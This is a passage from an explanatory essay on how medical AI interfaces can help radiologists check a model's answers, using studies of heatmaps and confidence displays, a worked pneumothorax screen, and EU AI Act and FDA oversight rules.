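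But people may notice a warning and still follow the answer. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most groups saw a model's estimate, and some also saw a heatmap. The heatmap came from the same model, came from a model trained to rely on a misleading clue in the background, or consisted of random marks around the edge of the picture.

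People's guesses were off by an average of 8.4 years with the estimate alone, 8.0 with the model's own heatmap, 8.5 with the misleading one and 8.7 with the random one. None of the heatmaps significantly changed accuracy or how closely people followed the estimate. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One person noticed that the model seemed bad at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

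A failed check should therefore change what the interface does. For example, the software could remove the failed sentence or send the film to a second reader. Chu's participants had to judge the maps for themselves, so an explicit label might work better than a strange-looking map, but that needs its own test.

Showing the model's confidence helps people check whether its answer is correct. One group in Chu's study saw an age range that widened when the model was less certain. Their average error was 8.0 years, not significantly better than with a single estimate. The range may still have given some protection against the model's mistakes. On photographs that people judged well and the model judged badly, two of the three best-performing displays made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI, but the third, the range, did not. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and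 colleagues, the model's confidence was also a better guide to its errors than the heatmap's position.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another useful warning. If an irregular edge appears in the explanations from only two of five runs, the overseer has reason to doubt that detail. All five explanations could include it and still be wrong, so the screen should show the count and avoid calling agreement "verified".

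### Holding the explanation back

When no available check can support an explanation, the interface could show only the answer. In Colin's experiments, people who saw unrelated maps did three to four points worse than people without maps in two of the three tasks, and slightly better in the third. These differences are small and could be due to chance. The skin cancer experiment is stronger evidence for leaving out the explanation, because text explanations increased lay people's agreement with wrong answers.

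Hiding every heatmap would also remove some useful warnings, since heatmaps halved biased decisions in the mammography experiment. A more selective interface would hide only the claims that have failed a check or that nobody can test, and show the overseer a notice that something has been hidden.

The FDA (2020), which regulates medical devices in the US, defines a class of software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans but does not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location". The clinician then examines the original image. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* describes one such tool for collapsed lungs. Without a heatmap, the clinician can't mistake one for proof, but has to search the whole film for what may be a very thin gap.

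### Reading the original first

An overseer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has an independent basis for checking the correctness claim, but may not make a better final decision. In the study by Chu and colleagues, one group of participants guessed the age, saw the model's estimate and then guessed again. Their final guesses were off by 8.5 years on average, compared with 8.4 for participants who saw the estimate immediately. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the delay did improve accuracy.

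In the mammography experiment, too, radiologists without heatmaps abandoned a correct first reading for a wrong AI grade almost as often as they followed a wrong grade they had seen from the start. Having radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's grade is still useful, because the hospital can record both decisions and count how often the grade led them to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct reading.

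### Is the extra time worth it?

Chu's participants took 5.2 seconds per photograph with the estimate alone, 5.4 with the range and 5.9 with the model's heatmap. They took 0.7 seconds longer with the heatmap than with the estimate alone, without a measurable gain. Medical decisions take longer and matter more, so a hospital would need to measure both the time added and the errors caught.

The value of a check depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and raises the chance of catching a wrong answer by ten percentage points. If half of the answers are wrong, as roughly half of the reported findings were in Chapagai's study, the radiologist catches one extra error every 20 minutes on average, after checking 20 films. If only 2% are wrong, catching one extra error takes an average of 500 films and more than eight hours.

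Slow checks make the most sense for alerts that are often false, or where a mistake would be especially harmful. The interface can show the size of the model input and the true heatmap cells on every film, because they take the reader almost no time to look at. Automatic intervention tests use computing time but need little of the reader's attention. Manual editing should be optional.

### A screen for a suspected collapsed lung

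Suppose a classifier shrinks a chest film of 35 by 43 cm to 224 by 224 pixels and gives it a score of 0.91 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A large pneumothorax can be an emergency, so the software should move the film to the front of the queue at once. The radiologist opens the original, records a first impression and then sees the following screen (the figures are invented).

| Subject | What the screen should say | What it should not say |
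|---|---|---|
| Answer | Suspected pneumothorax. Radiologists here confirmed 124 of the last 200 alerts with similar scores. Our tests included no gaps under 5 mm. | Pneumothorax, 91% certain. |
| Location | The score depended on the upper outer edge of the right lung. Replacing this area with normal lung texture lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.31–0.40. The same edits on the left left it at 0.88 or higher. | Pneumothorax found here (with an arrow or a smooth red spot). |
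| Feature | The original shows a thin line at the edge of the lung. The line is very faint in the model input, and removing it lowered the score by only 0.01. This test found no sign that the model relied on it. | The model recognised the pneumothorax by the thin line at the edge of the lung. |
| Model input | The model received the whole film at 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel covers 1.6 × 1.9 mm. Open the exact input. | The model analysed the full-resolution film. |

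The answer line gives the hospital's own record because a score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean a 91% probability. At this hospital, radiologists confirmed only 62% of similar alerts. The size limit is also realistic, since Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* describes a tool meant only for suspected pneumothoraces of 5 mm or larger. A 5 mm gap is about three pixels wide in this model's input.

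The radiologist may confirm the pneumothorax from the thin line on the original but reject the claim that the model used that line. Both judgements can be correct, because the model may have responded to the dark gap beside the line.

The radiologist may instead suspect that the line is a fold of skin, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. The location test can't settle this, because a model misled by the fold would depend on the same part of the film. A second X-ray or a CT scan could show whether the line is a fold or the edge of the lung.

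Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier might learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease. If a tube is visible on the film, the software should cover it, run the model again and show the new score on an extra line. Even if the score stays the same, the software shouldn't report that the model used no shortcuts, because the test checked for only one.

If the software can't complete the location test, the screen should show "location not tested" and leave out the heatmap. If the score is too low for an alert, the screen should show "no alert", not "no pneumothorax". The EFAI tool, for example, is not intended to rule out pneumothorax.

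### What the law expects of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty on the companies that supply high-risk systems. Under its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, they must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand its relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
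- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It does not specifically require that the overseer see the model's input. But a radiologist who doesn't know that the model received a 224-pixel copy could hardly understand its limits, so there is a good case for disclosing at least the copy's size.

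These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and credit assessment. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, as the National Law Review notes.

The rules generally apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only once their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit parts of the Act, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

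In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's written report.
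3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that analyses a chest film fails the first condition, so it remains a medical device however well it explains its answer. One of the FDA's examples is software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that only turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, provided it meets the other conditions. A reviewer can read everything that this second kind of software received.

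For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs and their quality, describe the algorithm and its testing in plain language, and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. It also advises them to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. Following these steps doesn't exempt a tool that reads X-rays from device regulation, but they are still sensible advice for designing its screen.

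The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. A patient with a large pneumothorax may need treatment before anyone can compare two images or try an edit, so the software should have the results of the standard tests ready when the radiologist opens the X-ray.
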